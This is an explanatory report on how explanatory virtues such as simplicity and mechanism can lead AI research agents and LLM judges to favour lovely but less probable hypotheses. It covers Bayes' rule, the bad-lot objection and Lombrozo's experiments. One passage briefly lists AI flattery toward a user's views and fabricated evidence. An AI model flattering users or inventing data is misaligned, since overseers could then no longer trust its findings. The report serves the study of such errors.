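# Explanatory virtues as a source of error in AI-generated scientific reasoning

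## What explanatory virtues are and what error they can cause

Explanatory virtues are qualities that make an explanation seem better, such as simplicity, breadth, unification or a clear mechanism. Scientists often use them to choose between hypotheses that fit the same data. Language models now propose hypotheses, run experiments and write up results, and they learned to do this from text in which people reason the same way. These qualities sometimes correlate with truth, but they can also make a claim attractive without making it more likely to be true. A model, or a person checking its work, could therefore accept an attractive explanation when a duller one has better support.

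Explanatory virtues are used in inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would, if true, explain the evidence better than its rivals. Cabrera gives an example in *Inference to the Best Explanation*. In the morning there is a full six-pack of beer in his refrigerator, and by evening one bottle is missing and nothing else is. He infers that his wife, the only other person in the house, drank it. The hypothesis that aliens stole the bottle would also account for its absence, but it would be a poor explanation.

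Lipton (2000), in an article also titled *Inference to the Best Explanation*, uses the scientific example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who in the nineteenth century looked for the cause of childbed fever, an often fatal disease among women giving birth in his hospital. Semmelweis considered epidemic influences in the district, overcrowding, poor diet and rough treatment. But almost all the cases came from one of the hospital's two maternity wards, and a cause present in both wards cannot explain why women fell ill in one rather than the other. Medical students went straight from autopsies to examining women, but only in the ward where the fever was common. Semmelweis inferred that the students were infecting the women, and had them disinfect their hands. The infection hypothesis also explained why women in that ward caught the fever before the disinfection began and not after.

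Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word "abduction" for a looser kind of reasoning than inference to the best explanation, which is what most writers now mean by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives his pattern: someone observes a surprising fact; if a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Peirce meant this mainly as an account of where hypotheses come from, and it does not compare a hypothesis with its rivals. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) shows that the pattern can therefore support two competing hypotheses. Nothing burns in a vacuum, which is a matter of course if burning needs oxygen from the air, but also if burning releases a substance, phlogiston, that the air must absorb. Gilbert Harman, who named inference to the best explanation in 1965,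 required the comparison: one infers the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than any other. He suggested that the better hypothesis might be simpler, more plausible, less ad hoc or able to explain more, but did not develop the idea further. Peter Lipton's 1991 book is the best-known attempt to say what "best" means.

### The main virtues

Discussions of explanatory virtues usually start with five criteria that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1972): accuracy, consistency, scope (called breadth below), simplicity and fruitfulness. Philosophers commonly add unification and mechanism. Most of the astronomical and chemical examples below are Kuhn's, but the Neptune example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011).

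| Virtue | Definition | Example | Fit or form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The theory's consequences agree with observation | The oxygen theory accounted for weight changes in chemical reactions | Fit |
| Consistency | The theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories | A motionless earth agreed with the accepted physics of falling stones and water pumps | Form within the theory; fit with background knowledge |
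| Breadth | The theory covers a wide range of observations | Natural selection accounts for the shared bone structure of hand, wing and fin, and also for useless organs | Partly fit |
| Simplicity | The theory has few parts | Copernicus needed one circle per planet for the rough motions, Ptolemy two | Form |
| Fruitfulness | The theory leads to new findings | Newton's theory, applied to the odd orbit of Uranus, led to Neptune | Fit with later data |
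| Unification | Separate observations hang together, so that each becomes more expected given the others | Newton brought motion on earth and in the heavens under one theory | Form |
| Mechanism | The explanation tells how the cause produces the effect | An account of opium's action on the nervous system | Form, until someone tests the steps |

The last column matters most for what follows. Fit is a relation between a hypothesis and data, so checking it requires data, whereas a reader can appreciate form, which is how the explanation is built, without any. The distinction is not sharp. Breadth counts as fit when the theory gets its many observations right, but a theory can also sound broad because its terms are vague enough to cover anything. Breadth also does not guarantee unification, since a list of unrelated claims may cover a great deal.

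Mechanism is harder to classify. Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, puts it among the virtues that concern evidence, under causal adequacy, which requires that a theory's causes plausibly produce the effects. The word "plausibly" weakens this requirement, because a reader can find a causal chain plausible before anyone has measured any of its links.

Her survey also shows that writers define the same virtue differently. Lipton uses "precision" to mean close agreement with data, while the philosopher Stathis Psillos uses it to mean a stated causal mechanism. "Consilience" means reach across several domains for one author and fit with background knowledge for another, so a researcher who asks a model to score hypotheses for consilience needs to say which meaning they intend. Definitions of different virtues can also overlap. Kuhn described simplicity as bringing order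 to phenomena that would otherwise be isolated, which is close to unification as defined above.

Kuhn thought that each criterion was imprecise and that the criteria often conflicted with one another. Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's in that it needed fewer circles to explain the gross features of planetary motion, but computing a planet's position on a given night took about as much labour in either system. Consistency with the physics of the day favoured Ptolemy. Accuracy favoured neither until Kepler revised Copernicus's system, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Accuracy can also favour different theories for different observations. The oxygen theory accounted better for the weights measured in chemical reactions, while the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do.

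How much working scientists rely on the virtues is less certain than the philosophical literature suggests. In *Theoretical Virtues in Scientific Practice*, Mizrahi searched a large archive of articles and book chapters, in nine subjects from astronomy to sociology, for words such as "simple" or "consistent" within ten words of "hypothesis", "model" or "theory". Scientists named virtues less than 30% of the time when they wrote about models, less than 20% for theories and less than 15% for hypotheses. Accuracy, consistency and simplicity came up most. As estimates of how much scientists rely on virtues, these figures could be too high, because the search words for accuracy include "fit", which also describes routine curve fitting, or too low, because a scientist can pick the simpler hypothesis without writing the word "simple".

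### Loveliness, likeliness and the error

Lipton named two possible meanings of "best" in "best explanation". The likeliest explanation is the one most probable given all the evidence. The loveliest is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. His example of an explanation that is likely but not lovely is the old joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power", which is almost certainly correct but explains next to nothing. Newtonian mechanics is an example of the reverse. Cabrera notes that Lipton ranked it among the loveliest explanations in science, although twentieth-century physics replaced it.

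Lipton argued that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and he thought the two usually agree. Whether they should agree is disputed. Cabrera's *Can There Be a Bayesian Explanationism?* (2017) argues that some virtues do not make a hypothesis more probable, and Miniati's *Explanatory Completeness* (2026) takes the argument up again. In a passage of his book quoted in Apologetics315's *Book Review* (2010), Lipton also gives a reason the two can differ, which is that likeliness depends on the total available evidence and loveliness does not, or not in the same way. A reader can therefore judge how lovely an explanation is from the report alone, but may need base rates, failed replications and rival results that the report omits to judge how likely it is.

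Suppose L and R are rival explanations, L is the lovelier, and E is all the available evidence. The error is to accept L because it is lovelier when R is more probable given the evidence, that is, when P(R | E) > P(L | E). For a language model, accepting L can only mean producing output that names L as the answer, gives L the higher probability, or bases the next experiment on L as though L were settled.

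The explanations have to be rivals. A chemist who accepts both the dormitive power of opium and a molecular account of its effect makes no mistake, because both can be true. The rival, R, need not explain much. When researchers first asked why smokers had more lung cancer, one rival to a causal link was coincidence. A null hypothesis like this (that the supposed effect or relationship is absent) will nearly always be the less lovely option.

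A reasoner can reach a false conclusion without making this error. A physicist in 1850 who accepted Newtonian mechanics believed something that later proved false, but the evidence of the time supported it. A reasoner can also make the error and be right by luck. In a milder version of the error, the reasoner ranks the explanations correctly but is too confident in the top one. For example, the evidence might make the neater explanation 60% probable, but the reasoner puts it at 90% because it is neat.

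AI-generated research can go wrong in other ways that look similar from outside. In fabrication, the AI invents evidence, such as a measurement or a citation to a paper that does not exist. In a coding or statistical mistake, the data are real but the number computed from them is wrong. In flattery, the AI shifts its answer toward what the user seems to believe, whether or not that is a good explanation. In the pure form of the error this report examines, the data are genuine, the calculations are right and nobody has hinted at a preferred answer, so checking sources and rerunning code would find nothing wrong. Real cases will often be mixed, as when a tidy explanation keeps people from looking for a bug.

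### What would demonstrate it

To show that an explanatory virtue causes error, researchers have to hold the evidence fixed, vary the virtue, and check whether the model's confidence changes more than it should. Finding that a model tends to choose explanations that are simple or have clear mechanisms is weak evidence of error, because those explanations might also be the best supported.

Suppose a laboratory instrument gives two abnormal readings at once, and its log records 300 earlier occasions with the same pair of readings. In 100 of them, a failing power supply disturbed both readings. In the other 200, there were two unrelated faults, a worn seal and a drifting sensor. Without other evidence, the probability that the power supply is the cause this time is one third. A reasoner who settles on it has chosen the simpler explanation even though the evidence favors the two separate faults.

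One such answer might instead result from another error, such as misreading the log. So the experimenter prepares a second version with the same counts, in which the 200 occasions also had a single cause, such as a damaged cable. The correct probability for the power supply is one third in both versions. If a model puts it at 60% when the rival explanation involves two faults and at 35% when it involves one, the 25-point difference is the effect of simplicity. The two versions should match in length, order and familiarity of wording, or the experimenter may measure the effect of those instead.

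The stated counts give "more than it should" a definite meaning. Without them, some movement may be reasonable, because one rare fault is often more probable than two rare faults together. Psychologists have run experiments of this type on people. Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* reviews one set in which a majority chose a two-cause diagnosis only once it was ten times as likely as the one-cause alternative.

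Other virtues are harder to isolate. Adding a mechanism to an explanation adds claims that could be false, so the explanation as a whole should, if anything, become less probable. Adding breadth may bring in new observations, which would change the evidence too. To test either virtue, researchers first have to work out how much confidence should change, then compare that with how much it does change.

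### Where a virtue can act in AI research

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. An AI research agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it search papers, write code, run experiments and report findings. An LLM judge is a language model used to score or rank hypotheses, papers or other outputs.

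Some philosophers doubt that these systems perform inference to the best explanation at all. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that a model generates text from learned associations, and that its answers look like explanatory reasoning because people wrote the training text. On their view, models produce candidate explanations but do not check them against reality unless other systems supply the check. This exception is important because a research agent that runs an experiment and reads the result has such a check available. The test above does not depend on who is right about reasoning, since it only compares outputs under two conditions. Floridi and colleagues also hold that models pick up patterns that match human explanatory preferences. This is a reason to run the test, because a model could pick up preferences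 that lead to error along with the useful ones.

Explanatory virtues can first influence a model's reasoning when it proposes hypotheses. As Dellsén explains, Lipton divided inference to the best explanation into generating a short list of hypotheses and then choosing from it, with explanatory considerations guiding both steps. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the chosen hypothesis may be only "the best of a bad lot". Had Semmelweis listed only overcrowding, diet and rough treatment, even a careful comparison would not have led him to the students' hands. Likewise, if a model lists only neat, single-cause explanations, it will choose one of them even if it compares them faultlessly. Confidence ratings will not reveal this problem, because the better hypothesis is not on the list to be rated. Detecting it requires checking which kinds of hypothesis are missing.

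An agent, or an LLM judge ranking its ideas, may then choose a hypothesis either to test or to believe. Testing a lovely but improbable hypothesis can be sensible if the test is easy to run and a positive result would be valuable. On one reading of Peirce, abduction only selects hypotheses worth investigating. The error begins when the agent or judge treats a ranking of what to test as a ranking of what is true.

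The last stage where explanatory virtues can cause error is the report and its review. An experiment may show that an effect occurs, while the write-up adds a mechanism claim, a statement of why it occurs, that the experiment didn't test. Semmelweis's comparison of the wards showed where the fever was, but he didn't test his account of how it got there until he introduced disinfection. An agent's paper can present the effect and the mechanism claim in one fluent paragraph without distinguishing what was tested. The overseer, meaning whoever checks or acts on the output, may then accept a wrong answer, which is known as false trust. Many pipelines could use an LLM judge as the overseer, and a judge with the same training as the agent may well rate the same explanations highly.

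## When a virtue is evidence that an explanation is true

A virtue is evidence for an explanation if having it makes the explanation more probable. The usual tool for working this out is Bayes' rule, a theorem about how confident someone should be in a hypothesis after learning new data. For two rival hypotheses, H1 and H2, and data D, its odds form is:

P(H1 | D) / P(H2 | D) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(D | H1) / P(D | H2)]

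The left side is the odds of H1 against H2 once the data are in. On the right, the first bracket is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the data, and the second is the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the data are if H1 is true than if H2 is. If H1 starts out half as probable as H2 but makes the data six times as probable, it ends up three times as probable. (A likelihood, the probability of the data given the hypothesis, is not the same as Lipton's "likeliness".)

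The right side has only these two factors, so a virtue that counts as evidence has to affect one of them. Accuracy affects the likelihood, because an accurate hypothesis gives the observed data a high probability. Simplicity can affect the prior. If most untested drugs do nothing, the simple hypothesis that a new drug does nothing should have a higher prior probability than its rivals.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, sort a longer list of virtues this way. They take the logarithm of Bayes' rule, which turns the multiplication into a sum, and split the sum into terms that match virtues psychologists and philosophers had already named. The likelihood splits into how well an explanation predicts each fact separately and how much better it predicts the facts together, which is the part of unification that data can show. The prior includes simplicity and a preference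 for explanations that reveal a mechanism. On this account, someone who gave every virtue its proper weight would be following Bayes' rule without calculating, and people who explain things badly give the virtues the wrong weights. A conspiracy theorist, for example, may overrate how well a theory links the facts and underrate how much the hidden connections it needs lower its prior probability.

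The scheme shows where each virtue would go, but not that people's actual preferences are good priors. Probability theory also limits virtues that add content, because the claim "A, and it works through mechanism B" can never be more probable than A alone, before or after seeing the data. Van Fraassen argued more broadly that explanatory reasoning cannot confirm anything, because it adds information and adding information does not confirm. McCain and Poston (2024), in *Explanatory Reasoning & Informativeness*, compare this to a sceptical argument that nobody should ever add a belief, and find several problems with it. Bayes' rule allows a middle position, in which a detailed explanation can become more probable than a rival if its details make the data probable enough to offset its lower prior, but can never become more probable than the same explanation without those details.

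### The penalty on flexible hypotheses

Some of the credit that a hypothesis deserves for simplicity is already included in its likelihood. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and writes down the sequence. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair. The other is that the coin has some unknown bias, with every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally probable before the tosses. The fair-coin hypothesis is simpler because it has no adjustable parameter, while the other has one.

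If the coin is fair, any particular sequence has probability (1/2)^10, or 1/1024. For the unknown bias, the calculation takes the probability of the sequence at each possible chance of heads, p, and averages. For a sequence with k heads this gives:

∫ p^k (1 − p)^(10 − k) dp = k! (10 − k)! / 11!, with p running from 0 to 1

With 6 heads the result is 1/2310, so the data favour the fair coin by about 2.3 to 1. With 9 heads it is 1/110, and the data favour the unknown bias by about 9.3 to 1.

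The reason is easier to see in the number of heads than in the sequences. The unknown-bias hypothesis gives each of the eleven possible totals a probability of about 9%. The fair-coin hypothesis gives six heads about 21% and nine heads just under 1%. A hypothesis that could fit any total gains little support from the one that occurs. A hypothesis that makes most totals unlikely gains more support when it is right and loses heavily when it is wrong. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, in *Is Ockham’s razor losing its edge?* (2025), call this kind of simplicity "parsimony by constraints".

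Suppose an analyst who began with equal priors sees nine heads, calculates odds of 9.3 to 1 against the fair coin, and then multiplies the fair coin's odds by ten because it is the simpler hypothesis. The odds become 10 to 9.3 in its favour, and the probability that the coin is fair rises from about 10% to about 52%. The analyst has counted simplicity twice, because the likelihoods already gave the fair coin an advantage for having nothing to adjust. That advantage was enough to make the fair coin the more probable hypothesis after six heads, but not after nine. The second adjustment leaves the analyst undecided when the evidence favours the other hypothesis by about nine to one, which is one form of the error of preferring a lovelier explanation to a better supported one.

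The same factor of ten would be correct if it came from knowledge about coins. If the analyst had drawn the coin from a bag with ten fair coins for every coin of unknown bias, the prior odds would be 10 to 1 in favor of a fair coin, and the coin would be about as likely to be fair as not. The final odds are the same in both cases, so anyone checking the analysis has to find out where the factor of ten came from.

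Van Fraassen argued in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that a rule of giving explanatory hypotheses a bonus would make a person's beliefs incoherent, meaning they would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In the coin example, before the tosses, the analyst thinks a fair coin is about 10% probable given nine heads. They would therefore sell for 10 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin is fair, with the sale void unless nine heads come up. If nine heads come up, the bonus raises their probability that the coin is fair to 52%, and they would buy the ticket back for 50 cents, losing 40 cents whether or not the coin is fair. A small side bet on getting nine heads, at a price the analyst considers fair, ensures that they also lose money if nine heads do not come up.

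Philosophers dispute whether this counts against inference to the best explanation, since its defenders need not endorse any such bonus. Climenhaga (2017), in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, calls van Fraassen's reading of those defenders uncharitable. But the coin calculation does not depend on the betting argument. Both hypotheses give the data a definite probability, and the bonus leads to the wrong answer.

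### Whether explaining the data adds support

The charge of double counting holds only if the ordinary calculation leaves nothing out. Roche and Sober defend a general version of that assumption in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant* (2013). Their argument concerns the claim, X, that H would explain D if both were true.

1. X adds support only if P(H | D & X) is greater than P(H | D), so that learning X should move someone who already knows D.
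2. It is not greater. Once someone knows D and has worked out P(H | D), learning X should change nothing.
3. X should not affect the prior probability of H either.
4. Whether it is rational to believe H depends only on its prior and on how much the data confirm it.
5. So the fact that H would explain the data gives no further reason to believe H.

Roche and Sober support the second premise with an example about smoking. Suppose a large survey records who smoked heavily before age 50 and who later got lung cancer. Joe, who was not in the survey, gets lung cancer. Because heavy smoking is more common among lung cancer patients, his cancer raises the probability that he smoked heavily. If he did, his smoking would explain his cancer. Roche and Sober say this further fact should not raise the probability again, because the survey already gives the proportion of heavy smokers among patients. The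 statistician R. A. Fisher proposed that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer. If he had been right, Joe's smoking would not explain his cancer, but the proportion would be the same.

The hypothesis being tested here is about Joe's past. Whether smoking causes cancer is a separate question, and Roche and Sober agree that evidence can settle it. If smoking causes cancer, getting people to stop should reduce cancer rates, but under Fisher's hypothesis it should not.

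For the third premise, they point out that a prior is usually a conclusion from earlier data, so the second premise covers it. That leaves priors based on no observations. How much a hypothesis explains depends on what happens. For example, "Joe smoked heavily" explains a lot if he gets lung cancer and much less if he doesn't. Someone who doesn't yet know which will happen has no explanatory reason to set the prior high rather than low.

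McCain and Poston, in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, reply that the argument treats explanatory facts and probabilities as separate when they often are not. Knowing that Newton's theory entails the planets' orbits may be the same as knowing that it would explain them. Anyone who has used that entailment to set P(D | H) has therefore already used the explanation. They accept that raising confidence again because of the explanation would be a mistake, but say the argument then only rules out "counting the same facts twice" and does not make explanation irrelevant.

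McCain and Poston had also argued, in an earlier reply, that explanations make confidence more stable. In their example, Sally and Tom draw ten balls from an urn, five red and five blue, and each gives the next ball a 50% chance of being blue. Only Sally knows that the balls would explode if the urn held unequal numbers of each colour. If the next ten balls are all blue, Tom should change his estimate and Sally should not. *Explanatoriness and evidence* (Roche and Sober, 2014) answers that Sally's knowledge about explosions keeps her estimate steady, and that having an explanation adds nothing. McCain and Poston respond that this knowledge is the explanation. The two sides agree about what Sally and Tom should believe, but disagree about whether to call the reason explanatory.

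Climenhaga raises the more substantial objection that the second premise fails even in the smoking case. If there were no causal connection of any kind between smoking and cancer, the pattern in the survey would be a coincidence, and there would be no reason to expect it in Joe. Suppose 20% of all people in the survey smoked heavily, 60% of the patients did, and there is a 10% chance that the difference is a coincidence. The probability that Joe smoked heavily is then 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%, or 56%. Learning that smoking and cancer are connected rules out coincidence and raises the probability to 60%, so an explanatory fact has added support for the claim that Joe smoked heavily.

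The gap shrinks as the survey grows, because coincidence becomes less credible. Roche and Sober are therefore nearly right when data are plentiful, and Climenhaga's objection is strongest when data are scarce. In *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, Lange (2023) argues that explanatoriness does have a special role, while Roche and Sober have defended stronger versions of their thesis.

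Roche and Sober's argument also assumes that a reasoner sees every logical consequence of a hypothesis, which no scientist does. They concede that without this assumption, learning that H would explain D might raise confidence in H by indicating that H entails D. An explanation's virtues can then serve as a rough estimate of a likelihood that nobody has calculated. Once someone calculates the likelihood, the estimate is no longer useful, and adding it to the result repeats the error of the tenfold bonus.

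### The best of a bad lot

Bayes' rule in odds form compares only the hypotheses it is given, so it does not answer van Fraassen's objection that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. He argues that believing a hypothesis means thinking it more likely true than false. Showing that a hypothesis is better than its listed rivals does not show that it meets this standard unless the truth is probably on the list, and comparing the listed hypotheses cannot establish that it is.

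Suppose there is a 60% chance that one of four listed hypotheses is true, and that if one of them is, there is a 70% chance it is the best one. The best hypothesis then has a 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, chance of being true. It is much more probable than the others on the list but still more likely to be false than true.

Van Fraassen considered three defenses of inference to the best explanation. The first is that people have a natural gift, perhaps from evolution, for thinking of the right hypotheses. He answered that natural selection rewards past success at survival, which is no guarantee about new theories of quarks. The second is that scientists have to choose something. But being forced to act on a hypothesis does not force anyone to believe it. A hiker who faces near-certain death from cold may reasonably jump a crevasse without thinking she will probably get across. The third is that explanatory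 power raises the probability that a hypothesis is true without guaranteeing it. He replied that there are probably many theories nobody has formulated that explain the evidence as well as the current best one, and that most of them must be false. Unless one knows something else that sets the current best apart, one should think it probably false too. He admitted that he thought he knew what was wrong with this argument, but maintained that defenders of inference to the best explanation could not answer it on their own terms.

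*Is the Best Good Enough?* (Lipton, 1993) restates the objection as two premises. The ranking premise is that scientists can reliably rank their theories by probability. The no-privilege premise is that they have no reason to think a true theory is among them. If both premises hold, believing the top theory would be like believing that Jones will win the Olympics because he is the fastest miler in Britain.

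The first of his two replies is that scientists can compare a theory with its negation, for example the claim that something causes a disease with the claim that it does not. One of the two must be true, so if scientists rank reliably, the one they put first is true. This reply is weaker than it looks, because to compare a theory T with "not T", a scientist needs the probability of the data if T is false. That probability is an average over every alternative to T, including those nobody has thought of. Anyone who grants that scientists can make this comparison reliably has already granted most of what van Fraassen denied.

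Lipton's other reply is stronger. Scientists rank theories with the help of background theories, which they use to judge how their instruments work, how plausible a new idea is and what the data mean. This ranking is reliable only if the background theories are roughly true, because badly wrong ones would often lead scientists to rank false theories above true ones. But the background theories won earlier rankings themselves, so they could be roughly true only if scientists had often thought of roughly true theories. The two premises therefore contradict each other.

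This shows that scientists who are good at ranking theories cannot also be consistently hopeless at thinking of true ones. It does not show that any particular list of theories contains the truth, and Lipton accepts that scientists sometimes fail to think of anything close to it. The risk is greatest when the question is new and the field has little reliable background knowledge. Lipton also suggests that the inference would be more accurately called "Inference to the Best Explanation if the Best is Sufficiently Good", which would require an explanation to be good enough in itself as well as better than its rivals. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* likewise recommends revising the inference, and argues that the most influential attempts to defend it unrevised do not answer the objection.

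### When simpler models do better

The coin example gives a reason to favour hypotheses that leave little room for adjustment. But people often use "simplicity" to mean having few causes, mechanisms or variables, which Dubova and colleagues call parsimony by components. The two kinds of simplicity usually go together, because each added part tends to bring something new to adjust. However, quantum electrodynamics, the physics of light and charged particles, has many theoretical components and makes extremely precise predictions. Conversely, a suitable equation with a single parameter can produce anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant. The automatic penalty applies only to flexibility, so anyone who wants to penalise an explanation for having many fixed parts has to justify that in the prior.

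Dubova and colleagues review when simpler models help science. They improve prediction when their simplifying assumptions are correct, especially if the data are few or noisy. A very flexible model can fit the noise in one dataset and then predict the next one badly. There is little evidence that complex models beat models using a few important variables at forecasting whether offenders will reoffend or how the lives of disadvantaged families will turn out. Simple models can also be easier to use under pressure, as with short decision trees for doctors choosing whom to treat first at an accident, but ease of use is a good reason to use a model, not evidence that it is true.

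Complex models do better when the simple ones leave out something that matters. Aspirin is known to act on the body in several ways, so a model that includes several side effects may predict better than one that assumes none, though assuming no effects may work well for an untested drug. Simple models of brain activity have produced rhythmic components when the activity was only changing slowly across space and time. The relation between the price of a LEGO set and the minimum age on the box can appear positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces. A reader who saw only one of these models could not tell from its form that anything was missing.

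Even the usual advice against using many parameters has exceptions. In one demonstration, researchers fitted polynomial curves to points generated from a cubic equation. Both the cubic curve and a curve of degree 1,000 predicted well. As parameters increase, prediction error can rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. This probably happens because the fitting procedure favours smooth curves among the many that fit, so the number of parameters overstates how flexible the model is in practice. It is still unclear how well such models predict in entirely new settings.

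A simple model that is wrong can also lead researchers to the wrong experiments. Dubova and colleagues describe a computer simulation of scientists who started with inadequate theories. Those who chose experiments at random learned better models than those who used their theories to choose them. Dubova and colleagues suggest that it can help to start with a complex model, learn the structure of the data and simplify afterwards. Psychologists took this approach with about 40 million human answers to moral dilemmas, using a complex model of the answers to refine simpler theories of moral judgment. These are selected cases, so they show that simplicity can fail as a guide to truth, but not how often it does.

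### Conditions for trusting a virtue

How strongly accuracy and precision support a hypothesis depends heavily on when it was stated. Suppose the ten tosses give six heads, and only then does someone propose that the coin's chance of heads is exactly 0.6. This hypothesis gives the sequence a probability of about 1/837, better than the fair coin's 1/1024. It also appears to have no adjustable parameter, but its author chose 0.6 to fit the tosses. That value was one of many covered by the unknown-bias hypothesis, which lost to the fair coin by 2.3 to 1. With nine heads, the correct ratio against the fair coin is 9.3 to 1, but proposing 0.9 afterwards raises it to about 40 to 1. A close fit is good evidence when researchers stated the hypothesis before seeing the data, or when they count all the versions they would have accepted.

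A prior that favors simple explanations needs support from the field in which it is used. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued that if the universe is simple, simple theories are more likely to be true. Van Fraassen replied that a simple whole can have complicated parts. The living descendants of Geoffrey of Monmouth, a medieval writer, are easy to define by ancestry, but picking them out by address and blood type would take an enormously long description. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, sees no reason to think that simplicity makes scientific theories more plausible in general. He cites the philosopher Wesley Salmon's remark that in anthropology and sociology a very simple hypothesis may be implausible because it is probably an oversimplification. If most effects in a field have had several causes, a single-cause explanation there should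 be considered less likely from the outset, even if such explanations have succeeded in physics.

Breadth and mechanism add claims to an explanation, so they count in its favor only when the added claims make the data more probable than rival explanations do. If a proposed mechanism predicts an intermediate step that rival hypotheses give little reason to expect, and an experiment finds that step, the result supports the mechanism. If the only data are those that suggested the mechanism, the added detail may make the explanation more satisfying but less probable than it would be without that detail.

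A virtue that meets these conditions still makes a hypothesis more probable only relative to the rivals it was compared with. To say that the best of these hypotheses is probably true, researchers also need to estimate the chance that the true explanation is not among them. They may be able to do this from past work on similar questions, for instance by checking how often early explanations of similar results were later replaced by ones nobody had proposed at the time. Without such a record, they can still report how the hypotheses compare with one another.

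## Simplicity

An explanation with one cause is often more probable than an explanation with two, because fewer things have to have happened. But one rare cause can be less probable than two common causes together. Most experiments on simplicity use cases where either one cause or a pair of causes would account for the same observations. "Simple" here means having few causes. Bayes' rule automatically favors a different kind of simplicity, which is leaving little room for adjustment.

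Suppose one disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and always causes both a rash and a fever. Two other diseases each affect 1 person in 20, independently of each other. One always causes the rash and the other always causes the fever. A random person has a 1/1000 chance of having the single disease and a 1/20 × 1/20, or 1/400, chance of having the other two. Either explanation makes the symptoms certain, so the likelihoods cancel, and for a patient with both symptoms the pair is 2.5 times as probable as the single disease. The two explanations would be about equally probable if the two more common diseases each affected 1 person in 32, since 1/32 × 1/32 is close to 1/1000.

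This calculation ignores the probability that the other causes are absent. If "she has the single disease" means that she has it and neither of the others, its probability is 1/1000 × 19/20 × 19/20. The probability that she has the pair without the single disease is 1/400 × 999/1000, so the odds in favour of the pair rise to about 2.8 to 1. The correction is small because all three diseases are fairly rare, but it can reverse the answer when the causes are common.

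### The alien diseases

Early experiments did not separate simplicity from probability. In one, people preferred to explain a woman's tiredness, weight gain and upset stomach by pregnancy rather than by mononucleosis, a lack of exercise and a virus. But pregnancy is also more probable than those three causes occurring together, unless pregnancy is very rare. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, separated simplicity from probability by using invented diseases, so that participants could not draw on what they knew about real ones.

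Participants read about Treda, an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection always causes only the spots. Nothing else is known to cause either symptom. Participants then chose the most satisfying explanation. Of those told nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone. That could be reasonable, because one disease is more probable than two if all three are equally rare.

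In the next experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50 aliens, while the number affected by each of the other two ranged from 50 to more than 600. Each student saw one set of numbers. In a third experiment, 108 students got no totals and instead watched aliens appear on a screen, some of them testing positive. The table gives the conditions for which Lombrozo reports percentages.

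| Odds, one disease to two | Probability of the one-disease explanation | Chose it after reading totals | Chose it after watching cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9:10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 2:3 | 40% | 61% | not tested |
| 1:2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1:10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

Someone who always picked the more probable explanation would choose the single disease only in the top row. The students did respond to the frequencies, and in the group that read totals, the strength of that response was statistically indistinguishable from the correct strength. But the students behaved as if the single disease had started with an advantage of about 4 to 1. For the patient with the rash and the fever, that advantage would turn odds of 2.5 to 1 for the pair into 1.6 to 1 for the single disease, a probability of about 62%.

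The factor of four is compatible with the common summary that people switch only when the complex explanation is ten times as likely. Lombrozo tested odds of 1:3 and 1:10 but nothing in between, and the fitted curve crosses 50% at about 1:5.

Poor arithmetic explains little of this. In the second experiment, 69% of the students correctly solved a separate problem that required multiplying two probabilities, but solving it was almost unrelated to which explanation they chose. They apparently did not see that the diagnosis also required multiplication. In a fourth experiment, Lombrozo did the multiplication for participants, telling them that about 73 aliens had both of the diseases in the two-disease explanation and giving the figures for the other pairs. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% at the same odds without that information.

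Finding an improbable explanation satisfying isn't a mistake, so the fourth experiment also had some students name the most *likely* explanation, without giving them the joint figures. When the single disease was less likely, at odds of 2:3, 46% still wrongly named it.

The third experiment also found an effect on beliefs. About 7% of the aliens had the single disease. At odds of 1:2, students who had chosen it as the explanation later estimated that 19% had it, while students who had chosen the pair estimated 8%. At 1:10 the estimates were 29% and 10%, but there were so few students that this difference alone could be due to chance. The students' estimates for the other two diseases were not distorted in this way. Those who settled on the simple explanation seem to have remembered its cause as more common than it was. This is worrying for research, because anyone who later asks them how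 common the disease is would get a figure that already favours their diagnosis.

### Which causes people count

The number of causes in an explanation depends on whether one counts all of them or only the unexplained ones. Insomnia can explain fatigue, a poor appetite can explain weight loss, and depression can explain both the insomnia and the poor appetite. Suppose one doctor says that depression caused a patient's insomnia and poor appetite, and another says that the patient isn't depressed and the two arose separately. The first explanation has three causes and the second has two, but the first leaves only the depression unexplained, while the second leaves both the insomnia and the poor appetite unexplained.

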